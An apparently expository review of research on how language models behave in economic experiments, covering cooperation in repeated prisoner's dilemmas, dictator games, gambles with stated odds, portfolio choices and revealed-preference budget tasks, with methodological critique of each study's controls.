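*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) makes the broadest comparison of successive releases, covering 25 models and 38 games. Its main result is that cooperation among OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over four generations, while Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. These rates are averages over ten cooperation games, including several versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

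"Four generations" is a generous count. The OpenAI series runs from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano, so it mixes two product tiers, and the Google series counts a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash as a separate step. Grouping the models by tier gives a less tidy picture:

| Product line | Cooperation rate by release |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | GPT-4o 50.3%, GPT-4.1 38.5%, GPT-5 6.3% |
| OpenAI Nano | GPT-4.1 15.1%, GPT-5 1.5% |
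| OpenAI, larger models | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google Flash | 2.0 8.3%, 2.5 28.5%, 3 56.8% |
| Google Pro | 3 56.2%, 3.1 35.7% |
| Anthropic Opus | 4.5 70.4%, 4.6 71.5% |

The fall in cooperation among OpenAI's small models and the rise among Google's Flash models are real and large. But OpenAI's larger models fell and then recovered, and Google's Pro model became less cooperative between versions 3 and 3.1. Affonso tested the larger models only against fixed strategies, with one trial each, so their rates are less precise and not strictly comparable with those of the small models, which also played one another.

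None of these trends shows whether the models became more or less concerned with their own payoffs, because most of the games lasted ten rounds and cooperation can earn more points when the opponent can respond. In the standard version of the game, a player earns 3 points per round if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 5 for defecting against a cooperator. Over ten rounds against an opponent that cooperates first and then copies the model's previous move, constant defection earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points and constant cooperation earns 30. The best plan, cooperating nine times and then defecting, earns 32. Cooperation earns nothing against an opponent that always defects. So GPT-5 Nano's near-total defection is not the behaviour of a consistent payoff maximiser, and a high rate of cooperation isn't evidence of altruism.

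This may also explain an apparent conflict with Li and Shirado, who found that DeepSeek-R1 cooperated less than DeepSeek-V3 in single-round games. In Affonso's mostly repeated games, R1 cooperated slightly more (36.6% against 31.0%). A model that reasons better about its payoff might cooperate less in single-round games and more in repeated ones.

The last round is closer to a dictator game, since the opponent can no longer reward or punish anything. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate dropped from 54.1% in round nine to zero in round ten, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation in itself, but adds that they may just not be inclined to reason backwards from the end of the game. A useful control would keep the payoffs and tell the model that its opponent is a program whose points go to nobody. Many of the opponents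 were simple programs, but the standard prompt described the opponent as "another player".

All 25 models in the study, including GPT-5 Nano, scored fairly similarly on coordination and strategic reasoning, so the extremes of cooperation are unlikely to come from a failure to follow the rules. I'm less confident about Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B. It cooperated after 22.2% of its opponents' defections but only 14.3% of their acts of cooperation, which fits no standard strategy. As with ada-001 in 2022, we would want to know whether it takes free points before calling its 19.9% cooperation rate selfish.

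### The nearest things to a control

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing comprehension separately. In its dictator game, Player A offers Player B a share of a pot of money. If B rejects the offer, B gets nothing and A keeps the whole pot, so A's best offer is zero. The paper tested models that anyone can download and run. Most offered close to half, but Google's Gemma 3 always offered nothing.

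As a sanity check, the researchers added a "pie game", in which A divides the pot and B chooses which part to take. Here an equal split is both fair and the best that a self-interested A can secure. The models offered about half, but a model that answers "half" to every question about dividing money would also pass this check, just as a model that always repeated the largest number would have passed the Accept wording. Gemma 3 distinguished the games, offering half in the pie game and zero in the dictator game. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Microsoft's Phi 4 offered about half in both. They may have been dividing the money fairly, or they may have failed to distinguish the games.

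A variation in the prompts turns out to be more revealing. Cook and colleagues sometimes asked the model to play as A and sometimes to advise A. Their published regression implies these average offers when the prompt didn't ask for reasons:

| Model | Advising Player A | Playing, addressed as "you" | Playing the role of "Player A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
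| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% |

Llama 4 Scout advised A to offer almost nothing, which shows it could identify the offer that pays A most. But it offered nearly half when it played as A. Confusion about the payoffs can't easily explain that difference, so the adviser prompt partly makes up for the missing control. However, B stands to gain in both versions, and we don't learn what Scout would take for itself if B weren't there.

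Other models' reasons are less reassuring. Phi 4's reason for offering 40% was that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted", and Gemma 3's reason for a low offer was "I'm betting you'll accept something rather than nothing". Both arguments belong to the ultimatum game, in which a rejected offer leaves both players with nothing. In the dictator game, A keeps the whole pot if the offer is rejected, so A has no reason to fear rejection. A model's explanation may not match what produced its choice, but the explanations for the generous offer and the selfish one both get the rules wrong.

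The researchers also disguised the dictator game as a currency trader's decision about what discount to offer a buyer, keeping the arithmetic the same. Offers generally moved towards zero, and those of both Llama 4 models reached it. Like the token task, this shows that models can find the highest payoff when less in the prompt suggests sharing. But the buyer still benefits from a discount, and the disguise changes the vocabulary and setting as well as the social distance. Cook and colleagues report that the disguise seemed to work partly by making models less likely to draw on what they knew of the research on such games. Their job-search task has no second player, but they used it to measure patience, not as a baseline for sharing.

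Without a baseline, the researchers had to assume part of what the control would have tested. They estimated how strongly each model dislikes unequal outcomes. For an offer p of up to half the pot, their formula values the outcome at

(1 − p) − α(1 − 2p),

where 1 − p is the share that A keeps and α measures how much A dislikes having more than B. Offering nothing is worth 1 − α and offering half is worth 0.5, so an equal split is better whenever α is above 0.5. The published estimates correspond to an α of about 3.7 for OLMo 2, compared with about 0.42 for people. But the term 1 − p builds in the assumption that the model values what it keeps. If OLMo 2 simply tends to write "half", the formula will still interpret this as a powerful dislike of inequality overcoming a desire for money.

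### Claimed and actual altruism

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, asked 24 models to rate their own altruism and then to make 17 forced choices, three times each. One choice was between keeping $10 and giving a stranger $5 of it. On average, the models chose the option that favoured others 65.6% of the time, while their self-ratings came to 77.5% when converted to a percentage. Andric calls the difference a "virtue signaling gap".

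The two figures come from different scales. The self-rating averaged 5.65 out of 7, which converts to 77.5% if the bottom of the scale counts as zero. But a self-rating of 5.65 isn't a prediction that the model will favour others in 77.5% of forced choices, so some of the gap may come from the conversion.

The model also makes no sacrifice, even a hypothetical one, by recommending that someone else give up $5. The prompts asked it to advise a friend, who bears the cost of any generosity, as Andric acknowledges. Andric chose this framing to discourage the cautious answers that models tend to give about themselves. In a pilot with a third, balanced option, every model had chosen that option every time.

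The lack of a non-social control matters most for the lowest scores. Mistral-nemo favoured others in 47.9% of its choices, and Andric lists it among the models that associate good words with altruism but don't act on it. But the order of the options was random, so a model that always answered "A" would also score about 50%. A control question, such as whether the friend should take $10 or $5 when nobody else is affected, would have shown whether mistral-nemo was weighing the friend's money against other people's needs or just picking a letter.

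## Gambles with stated odds in models of 2024 to 2026

An even chance of £12 or nothing is worth £6 on average, so a model that maximises expected value chooses it over a sure £5 but not over a sure £7. In June 2026, Marks and Vollberg gave nine models choices like this, with nobody else's money at stake (*The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano picked the option with the higher expected value almost every time, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did only slightly better than chance.

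These gambles are harder than the 2022 token task because the best option often isn't the one with the largest number. They are still easy by most standards, since the arithmetic rarely goes beyond halving a sum when the odds are even.

### A gamble or a sure sum

Each model played the part of 30 participants. A participant here is a separate series of queries with its own randomly drawn amounts, and all nine models faced the same 30 series. Each participant made 90 choices, in three equal groups:

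- an even chance of a win or nothing, against a smaller sure win
- an even chance of a loss or nothing, against a smaller sure loss
- an even chance of a win or a loss, against a guaranteed £0

The amounts ranged from £0.20 to £12 and were not paid out. Marks and Vollberg used the system message to ask the model to select the option "that you would prefer", which left the goal open. They made many of the choices close on purpose. In the first two groups, about half of the sure sums were within 20% of the gamble's expected value, so a model that estimated the odds only roughly would often choose the option with the lower expected value.

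The table shows the share of trials in which each model took the gamble when the gamble's expected value was higher than, lower than or equal to that of the sure option. The last column is a balanced score calculated from the first two.

| Model | Gamble better | Gamble worse | Equal | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 99.9% | 0.2% | 14.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 2.6% | 27.8% | 98% |
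| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.9% | 5.6% | 26.4% | 96% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97.2% | 8.6% | 38.1% | 94% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.3% | 10.0% | 38.1% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% | 31.6% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.0% | 21.2% | 22.7% | 76% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 82.9% | 53.6% | 56.6% | 65% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.9% | 22.8% | 10.8% | 55% |

The balanced score is the mean of the rates of correct takes and correct refusals. GPT-4o Mini took 82.9% of the gambles that were worth taking, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5. But it took 53.6% of those that weren't, so it correctly refused only 46.4%, and its score is (82.9 + 46.4) / 2, or about 65%. A model that always gambled or never gambled would score 50%. Looking at the Accept and Refuse wordings separately in the token task is the same precaution.

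GPT-4o Mini leans towards gambling and Llama 4 Maverick towards refusing. But caution alone doesn't explain Maverick's choices, because the model took gambles with a lower expected value than the alternative twice as often as gambles with an equal one. That is odd for a chooser with any steady attitude to risk, though the comparison is rough because the mix of wins and losses differs between the two columns. Marks and Vollberg fitted several standard theories of choice to Maverick's answers, and none fitted well.

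Two developers have both an older and a newer model in the table. At OpenAI, the score rises from 65% for GPT-4o Mini to 99.9% for GPT-5 Nano. At Meta, it falls from 76% for Llama 3.1 70B to 55% for Llama 4 Maverick.

The OpenAI comparison also sets a conversational model against a reasoning model, and the test format favours the reasoning model. The prompt required models to give their choice and "not add any other text". A reasoning model can do the arithmetic in its hidden working before it replies, but a conversational model has to answer immediately. The scores of GPT-4o Mini and the two Llamas therefore depend partly on how well they can compare expected values without writing out the arithmetic.

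### How the models break ties

In about a fifth of the choices, the gamble and the sure option had the same expected value, so either answer is consistent with maximisation. Eight of the nine models usually took the sure option.

GPT-5 Nano took 14% of the gambles whose expected value equalled the sure sum and 99.9% of those whose expected value was higher. It seems to have compared expected values first and favoured the sure sum only when they were equal. That preference resembles risk aversion, but a chooser who disliked risk would also give up a little expected value to avoid it, which GPT-5 Nano almost never did.

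The pattern is even clearer in a second task, which Marks and Vollberg framed as stock trading. The model could buy or decline a stock that was equally likely to rise by one percentage or fall by another. Some of these pairs were as close as a 10% rise and a 9% fall. GPT-5 Nano and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 bought at least 99.9% of the stocks with a positive expected return and none with a negative one. They also declined all 184 stocks whose possible gain equalled the possible loss.

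The nine models showed little of the loss aversion seen in humans. People typically accept a 50-50 gamble only if the possible gain is about twice the possible loss. The equivalent fitted ratios for the models ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, and eight of the nine were below 1.2.

### Reported feelings and actual choices

Marks and Vollberg mainly wanted to know whether models choose what they say they would enjoy. They asked each model to rate how it would feel about winning or losing a given sum, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). When the models rated one sum at a time, their ratings rose very slowly with the amount.

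For Kimi K2.5, the fitted rating for winning £x is about 18.4 × x^0.2. This gives a £12 win a rating of about 30.2, so an even chance of £12 or nothing has an average rating of about 15.1, counting nothing as zero. A sure win of 38p has the same rating. If Kimi had chosen by these ratings, it would have taken 38p over a gamble worth £6 on average, but it took 94.3% of the gambles with the higher expected value.

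Marks and Vollberg point out that they asked for ratings and choices differently, so the two may still be related. Each choice put two options side by side, while the ratings came one at a time. When Kimi and GPT-5 Nano rated all the sums in a single list, the ratings rose almost in proportion to the money. The models may rely on a vague impression when they have one number to judge and calculate when they have several. Even so, Marks and Vollberg found no robust evidence that the ratings explained the choices better than the sums of money did.

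### When earlier answers stay in view

All the rates in the table come from fresh prompts that each contained a single choice. For Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 Nano, Marks and Vollberg also ran a version in which every prompt began with the earlier questions and the model's answers, both ratings and choices.

With the running history, Kimi's balanced score fell from 92% to 74%. It took 73.9% of the better gambles, down from 94.3%, and 26.1% of the worse ones, up from 10.0%. GPT-5 Nano's score hardly changed, at 99%. Putting all the gambles into one long list lowered Kimi's score only to 90%.

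Kimi's own past choices are a plausible cause of the drop. In the stock task, Marks and Vollberg included only ratings in the history, to keep the models from settling into a habit such as gambling at a fixed rate. Kimi's score on that task fell only from almost 100% to 94%. But the stock task was also easier, which may explain the smaller drop instead.

This is one of the few hints about how agents might make such choices in a long task, where their earlier steps normally stay in the prompt. It covers only two models, and their results differ. But it shows that a rate of over 90% on isolated questions may not hold after a change that leaves every payoff the same.

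### Reasoning models come close to maximising

Ge and colleagues compared 20 models with an imaginary chooser who always takes the highest expected value. Seven were commercial or frontier models, and the rest were open models and intermediate versions from their training. The study used three pairs of gambles, all small variations on classic problems, to make it less likely that the models had memorised the answers:

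| Option A | Option B | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Each pair also had a version with losses, in which the better option becomes the worse one. The researchers varied the order of the options, the way they presented the odds and whether they asked for an explanation. They asked each model every resulting question ten times and recorded how often it picked a given option.

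They then correlated these frequencies with the choices of the imaginary maximiser. The correlations ranged from 0.86 to 1 for the frontier reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and were below 0.5 for the conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5).

For the reasoning models, a correlation near 1 with the maximiser's choices implies a maximisation rate near 100%, because these models also gave very consistent answers when asked the same question again. The correlation alone would not show this, since a model that picked the better option only 60% of the time in every condition would also have a correlation of 1.

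The researchers also gave the gambles to 360 people in the United States, whose choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with the maximiser's. Ge and colleagues say people look almost indifferent to expected value here because the chosen pairs bring out the ways people depart from it. There were also only three pairs, and the correlation doesn't reflect how much a person gives up by taking the option with the lower expected value, which is just 0.36 in the first pair but 500 in the second.

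### Order, losses and past outcomes

Changing the order of the two options doesn't change the payoffs, so it shouldn't matter to anyone who cares about them. It hardly affected the reasoning models' choices, but it often changed those of the conversational models. When a model's choice depends on which option comes first, it's hard to interpret that choice as any preference, whether for money or safety.

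The test with losses is harder to interpret. Ge and colleagues counted a model as consistent if it picked opposite options in the winning and losing versions of a pair, as a maximiser would. The reasoning models did well on this measure, and the conversational models did badly. The researchers were surprised that people also did better than the conversational models.

The scoring may explain it. People often prefer a sure win of 3,500 to an 80% chance of winning 5,000, but would rather risk an 80% chance of losing 5,000 than accept a sure loss of 3,500. Both choices have the lower expected value, yet someone who makes them gets a perfect score because one is safe and the other risky. Someone who takes the certain option both times, out of caution, gets zero. A low score on this test can therefore come from a coherent dislike of risk.

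Another set of questions gave the model a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs for each option instead of the odds. For example, a question might list 15 payoffs of $100 and 5 of nothing rather than state "a 70% chance of $100". GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 stayed close to the maximiser and Gemini 2.5 Pro moved somewhat further away, while the conversational models' choices changed a lot.

These lists require more arithmetic because the model has to average long rows of numbers. They are also noisy. In the first pair, an average over 20 payoffs will typically be off by about 10, far more than the true difference of 0.36. Frontier conversational models came closer to maximising with 100 payoffs than with 20, which Ge and colleagues take as evidence that prompt length wasn't the problem.

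Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most of the conversational models closer to maximising, but asking for a brief mathematical explanation often helped less. The prompt asked for "A" or "B" plus the explanation, so a model could easily name its choice first and justify it afterwards. We therefore can't tell from this test what the models would have chosen if they had done the calculations first.

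### Training and release date

In Marks and Vollberg's table, the three oldest models score lowest, but they are also all conversational, so we can't tell from the table whether age or training explains their low scores.

In tests by Ge and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was far closer to the maximiser than Claude Haiku 4.5, released that October. This is the opposite of what release date alone would predict.

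The best evidence comes from open models that have conversational and reasoning versions of the same size. Ge and colleagues estimated how consistently each version chose the option it valued more. An estimate near zero means the choices look random, while the upper limit of 1,000 means the model almost always chose the option it valued more.

| Conversational → reasoning version | Decisiveness with wins | Decisiveness with losses |
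|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B: Instruct → Math | 57 → 1,000 | 0.01 → 403 |
| Qwen3 30B: Instruct → Thinking | 56 → 726 | 0.01 → 1,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B: Instruct → Think | 215 → 1,000 | 121 → 1,000 |

The exact values mean little because several are at the limit, but the difference is in the same direction in all three pairs. The advantage was less reliable with lists of past payoffs. Qwen2.5 Math dropped from 1,000 to 7 for wins, while the Think version of Olmo stayed at 1,000.

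The Allen Institute for AI also publishes versions of Olmo 3 from partway through training. The Think model was already at 1,000 for wins and 509 for losses after its first stage of tuning, which taught it to imitate worked examples. The later stages made little difference when the prompt stated the odds.

The conversational version of Olmo started from that same early Think model. After the first stage of its own tuning, its values had fallen to 309 and 130, so it had lost some of the effect of the reasoning training. This suggests that the gap doesn't depend only on how much mathematics a model has learned. Learning to answer directly may also make a model less likely to use what it knows.

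Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that models from several families came closer to maximising expected value when they reasoned at length before answering. With reasoning switched on, Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B switched sharply from the sure sum to the gamble at about the point where their expected values were equal. The researchers report that reasoning models behave this way without being told to maximise.

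A prompt can easily override this default. When asked to act afraid, Qwen3 almost never gambled, whatever the payoffs. It also strongly preferred a known 50% chance to an unknown one, much as davinci-003 in 2022 had preferred a certain sum to an unspecified random draw.

Asking a conversational model to reason is a poor substitute for training. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, told four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The models' choices generally became less random, but a bias towards one position in the list grew stronger in three models and changed direction in the fourth. The effect on risk aversion was mixed.

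In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 with extended reasoning turned off. The models chose between a sure sum of 5 to 15 tokens (points in a game) and a gamble with a 50% chance of winning 20 tokens and otherwise nothing.

For each model, the researchers estimated the sure sum at which it switched away from a gamble worth 10 tokens. A maximiser gambles against a sure 9 and takes a sure 11. If it also takes the sure 10, which is a tie, its estimated switching point is about 9.5. The estimate for the full-size models rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. A model that switched cleanly at 7.57 would take a sure 8 or 9 over the gamble, so it would maximise on eight of the ten sums that aren't ties. A model that switched cleanly at 9.49 would maximise on all ten.

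The smaller models approached the maximiser's switching point less directly. For the smallest size, the switching point fell from 8.97 in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 in GPT-5.4. By GPT-5.6, the switching points for all sizes were within half a token of the maximiser's.

A recent model can maximise without extended reasoning. But the largest jump in maximisation rate among the full-size models came between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, when OpenAI also moved to models trained in reasoning, and that training may carry over to answers given without extended reasoning. In the 2025 evidence, the type of training predicts the maximisation rate better than the release date does. This comparison is harder to make for OpenAI's 2026 models, because they choose much as a reasoning model would even without extended reasoning.

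### Older and newer models in seven families

Mikaelson and colleagues also compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, using even gambles of various sizes. When the prompt contained only the numbers, the newer Claude Sonnet, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models were close to risk-neutral at every size, unlike their predecessors. Llama and Zhipu AI's GLM became more cautious, and Kimi changed little. The Llama result agrees with the decline that Marks and Vollberg found in Meta's models, although the older model here was Llama 3.3.

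The trend was more uniform when the gamble came with a story, such as a choice between crop varieties or pension funds. In these gambles, the newer model departed less from expected value in six of the seven families, all except GLM. Many of the stories involve other people's welfare, which makes the choices social, but the models' written reasoning helps to explain why the older models maximised less.

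Two other language models classified that reasoning, including 13,538 replies in which a model chose the option with the lower expected value. Most of the models calculated the expected value in at least 93% of these replies and rarely got it wrong. Older models more often let details of the story outweigh the numbers, while newer models tended to ignore the story. Among the GPT replies that maximised expected value, the share that never engaged with the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

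The older models could do the arithmetic. If their written reasoning is a fair guide to how they chose, they didn't treat the result as decisive, so better arithmetic isn't the main reason for this trend. In the token task of 2022, by contrast, the weaker models probably didn't understand the offer.

Newer models don't necessarily care more about their own payoff than older ones. In the token gambles, Mikaelson and colleagues had models choose for themselves, for a person or for another AI. Five of the nine models treated these recipients differently, usually by taking fewer risks for a person. The other four, GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B, made no meaningful distinction. If a model maximises equally for every recipient, a high rate of maximising for itself is weak evidence of self-interest.

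### Large stakes and refusals

Models that maximise with small sums don't always do so with large ones. In another experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues raised the expected value of a 50-50 gamble from $10 to $10 million, at which point it paid either $5 million or $15 million. For that largest gamble, Claude Sonnet 5 would have accepted a sure sum of roughly $7.6 million, about 24% below the expected value. At $10, its discount was about 10%. GPT-5.6's discount rose from zero to about 8% over the same range, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 also became more cautious.

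Many people would make the same choice with that much money at stake, and it would be sensible for them. It's less clear why it would make sense for a model, which has no use for the money. The researchers suggest that the models may be reproducing human caution from their training data, or that later training may have made them careful when the consequences look serious.

Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of the expected value at all stakes, which is surprising because it came last in Marks and Vollberg's test. The prompts probably explain much of the difference. Mikaelson and colleagues stated the gamble's expected value in this prompt and asked for reasons before the answer, while Marks and Vollberg did neither. Maverick seems able to follow the expected value when the prompt states it, so its 55% in Marks and Vollberg's test is a poor measure of what it would do with more help.

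Anthropic's Opus models fit the general trend least well. Opus 5 was slightly cautious with its own tokens, switching at 9.10, and its choices varied more than those of other leading models. For example, showing the sure sums together instead of separately moved its switching point by about 1.5 tokens.

No rate is available for Opus 5.5 on gambles over its own tokens because a safety filter, which gives no reasons, blocked every request. The filter also blocked up to a third of requests in some sets of gambles with no story attached. In a scenario about the model's autonomy, the refusal rate was 1% when the sure option came first and 89% when the gamble came first. The filter was evidently reacting to the wording, so the refusals are weak evidence of how Opus 5.5 would choose.

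## Dominated options and consistent choices in portfolio and budget tasks

Two kinds of test can detect bad choices that caution wouldn't explain. One offers two options, one better than the other in every respect. The other collects many choices and checks whether a single ranking could explain them all. Large recent models do very well on both tests, but a model can pass both and still earn much less than the maximum.

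### Portfolio choices in a single token

Buchanan and Foster ran the first kind of test in June 2026 for *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They tested twelve models that answer without extended reasoning: seven open models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, and five commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Each prompt gave the expected return and standard deviation of two annual portfolios. Standard deviation measures how widely the return varies around its average. The question was which portfolio "you prefer", which left the goal open. The prompt ended with the words "I choose Option" so that the model's next token would be its answer, and the model therefore could not write out any reasoning first.

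The researchers used 170 portfolios, with returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. In some pairs, one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower standard deviation. Someone who is cautious, or who cares only about expected return, should choose that portfolio. Someone who enjoys risk could still prefer the other, so the meaning of "dominated" is slightly weaker here than for a bet that pays less on heads and no more on tails.

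### From scores to choices

Before producing a token, a model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A rule called softmax then converts these scores into probabilities. If u_A and u_B are the scores of the two labels and τ is the temperature, the probability of choosing A rather than B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B)/τ)).

At a given temperature, A's probability depends only on the difference between the scores. At a temperature of 1, a lead of 2 gives A a probability of 88%. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the lead and raises the probability to 98%.

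Economists use the same formula for human choices, treating each option's score as its utility, but they have to infer the utilities from what people choose. Buchanan and Foster could read the open models' scores directly. They couldn't see the scores of most of the commercial models, so they asked those models each question at least 20 times and counted the answers. They also presented each pair in both orders so they could remove any advantage from an option's label or position.

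A model passed the dominance test, called monotonicity in the paper, if it was more likely to choose the better portfolio, even with a probability of only 51%. All twelve models, from GPT-4o mini (released in July 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed on every pair, so the test can't show any improvement between releases.

A model with a perfect score can still pick the dominated portfolio. Suppose one portfolio has a 12% return and a 20% standard deviation, and another has a 5% return and a 30% standard deviation. The published estimates imply that, at a temperature of 1, Google's Gemma 4 would choose the better one practically every time, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B would choose it only about 60% of the time. Llama ranks the two correctly, but the scores it gives them are so close that random sampling often selects the worse one.

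### When taking the lower return is not a mistake

Most real portfolio choices involve a trade-off between return and risk. To estimate how each model handles it, Buchanan and Foster assumed that a model values a portfolio at

V = μ − βR,

where μ is the expected return and R is the variance (the standard deviation squared) plus the square of the return. If β is zero, only the expected return counts. The higher β is, the more return the model will give up to reduce risk.

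Their sample prompt offers portfolio A, with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation, and portfolio B, with 12% and 20%. In decimals:

- R for A is 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.0125.
- R for B is 0.20² + 0.12² = 0.0544.

B's return is higher by 0.07 and its R is higher by 0.0419, so the two portfolios are equally good when β is 0.07 / 0.0419, or about 1.67. A model with a β above 1.67 is correct to pick the portfolio that returns 5% over the one that returns 12%.

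None of the twelve models is that cautious. Their estimated β ranges from 0.3 to 1.1 in the same decimal units, so all of them should favour B. But if B returned 8% with a standard deviation of 35%, the switch to A would happen at a β of about 0.26, and all twelve should favour A despite its lower return.

Counting how often these models took the higher expected return could therefore give a high or a low maximisation rate, depending on which pairs the prompts contained. This also makes rates from different studies hard to compare.

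The table lists the models from least to most risk-averse, with three further tests on which 1 is a perfect score:

| Model | Risk aversion (β) | Identical portfolios | Useless third option | No cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
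| Gemma 4 31B | 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

The last column concerns cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Cycles can cost a model money, because a trader could keep charging it a small fee to swap each option for one it prefers. They were rare in every model except Claude Haiku 4.5, whose preferences formed a cycle in about a seventh of the cases where one was possible. Some of those cycles may be sampling noise, since the researchers estimated each of its preferences from 25 replies.

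### Position, a third option and wording

In the test with identical portfolios, an unbiased model should choose each label half the time, but most models nearly always chose the same label. This doesn't lower their payoff there, but position also affected other choices.

To test whether position affected choices, Buchanan and Foster swapped the two portfolios and checked how often each open model still favoured the same position. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons with a dominated portfolio, but it happened in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk and in 42% of those where the two portfolios had about the same estimated value.

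The third-option test adds a portfolio C that is worse than both A and B, and checks whether the odds between A and B stay the same. A threefold change in the odds gives a score of 0.5. Gemma 4 scores only 0.12, but a model that almost always picks the same option can score low after a very small change in its choices. If the probability of choosing A over B drops from 99.99% to 99.9%, the odds change tenfold and the score is only 0.18. Llama 3.1 8B, whose scores for the options are nearly equal, does best on this test.

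Changing the wording of the prompt had a larger effect on risk aversion. The researchers tested the seven open models on two other wordings with the same numbers. All seven still passed the dominance test on every pair, but the β of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.91 to 0.02 when the prompt set out the portfolios in a compact list. This model should therefore favour the 5% portfolio over the riskier 8% one with the original wording, but favour the 8% one with the compact list.

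The prompt's wording also affects comparisons between generations. With the original wording, Gemma 4 31B looks much less risk-averse than the older and smaller Gemma 2 9B (0.4 against 0.8), but with the third wording, both are at about 0.5.

A developer can also set a model's attitude to risk deliberately. Buchanan and Foster trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B towards a β of 0.01, which is almost pure maximisation of expected return, and another towards 0.45. On pairs not seen in training, the estimates were 0.009 and 0.456. Each training run took at most two and a half hours. A model that nearly always takes the higher expected return may therefore do so because it was trained to, and we can't tell from its choices alone whether it was.

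### Contradictions in a budget task

Instead of assuming a formula such as V, a budget task looks for contradictions between choices. Suppose someone with 100 points to spend in each round buys meat and tomatoes as follows:

| Round | Price of meat | Price of tomatoes | Basket chosen | Cost of the other round's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 point | 2 points | 20 meat, 40 tomatoes | 80 points |
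| 2 | 2 points | 1 point | 40 meat, 20 tomatoes | 80 points |

In round 1, the chooser bought 20 meat and 40 tomatoes, though it could have bought 40 meat and 20 tomatoes and had 20 points left for more food. If it wants more food, it must prefer the basket it bought. The same reasoning shows that in round 2 it must prefer 40 meat and 20 tomatoes. The two choices are inconsistent, because no ranking can put each basket above the other.

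The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions. A chooser reveals a preference for basket x over basket y by buying x when y costs no more. If the chooser also reveals a preference for y over z, then x counts as preferred to z. Under GARP, a chooser who prefers x to y, directly or through such a chain, must never buy y in a round where x is strictly cheaper.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains that economists rely on GARP because of a theorem Sydney Afriat published in 1967. The theorem shows that choices satisfy GARP if and only if some fixed set of preferences, in which more of each good is better, could have produced them. So if a model's choices satisfy GARP, no further test of those choices can show that the model was irrational in this sense.

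GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so researchers usually report the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), the score based on shrinking every budget. In the example, the CCEI is 0.80. With only 80 points to spend, the chooser could still buy the other basket but would have nothing left over, so the two choices no longer contradict each other.

### GPT-3.5 in 2023 and four models in 2025

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave 25-round budget tasks to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In the four versions of the task, the model divided points between two risky assets, between money today and money in a month, between itself and a stranger, and between meat and tomatoes. It completed each version 100 times.

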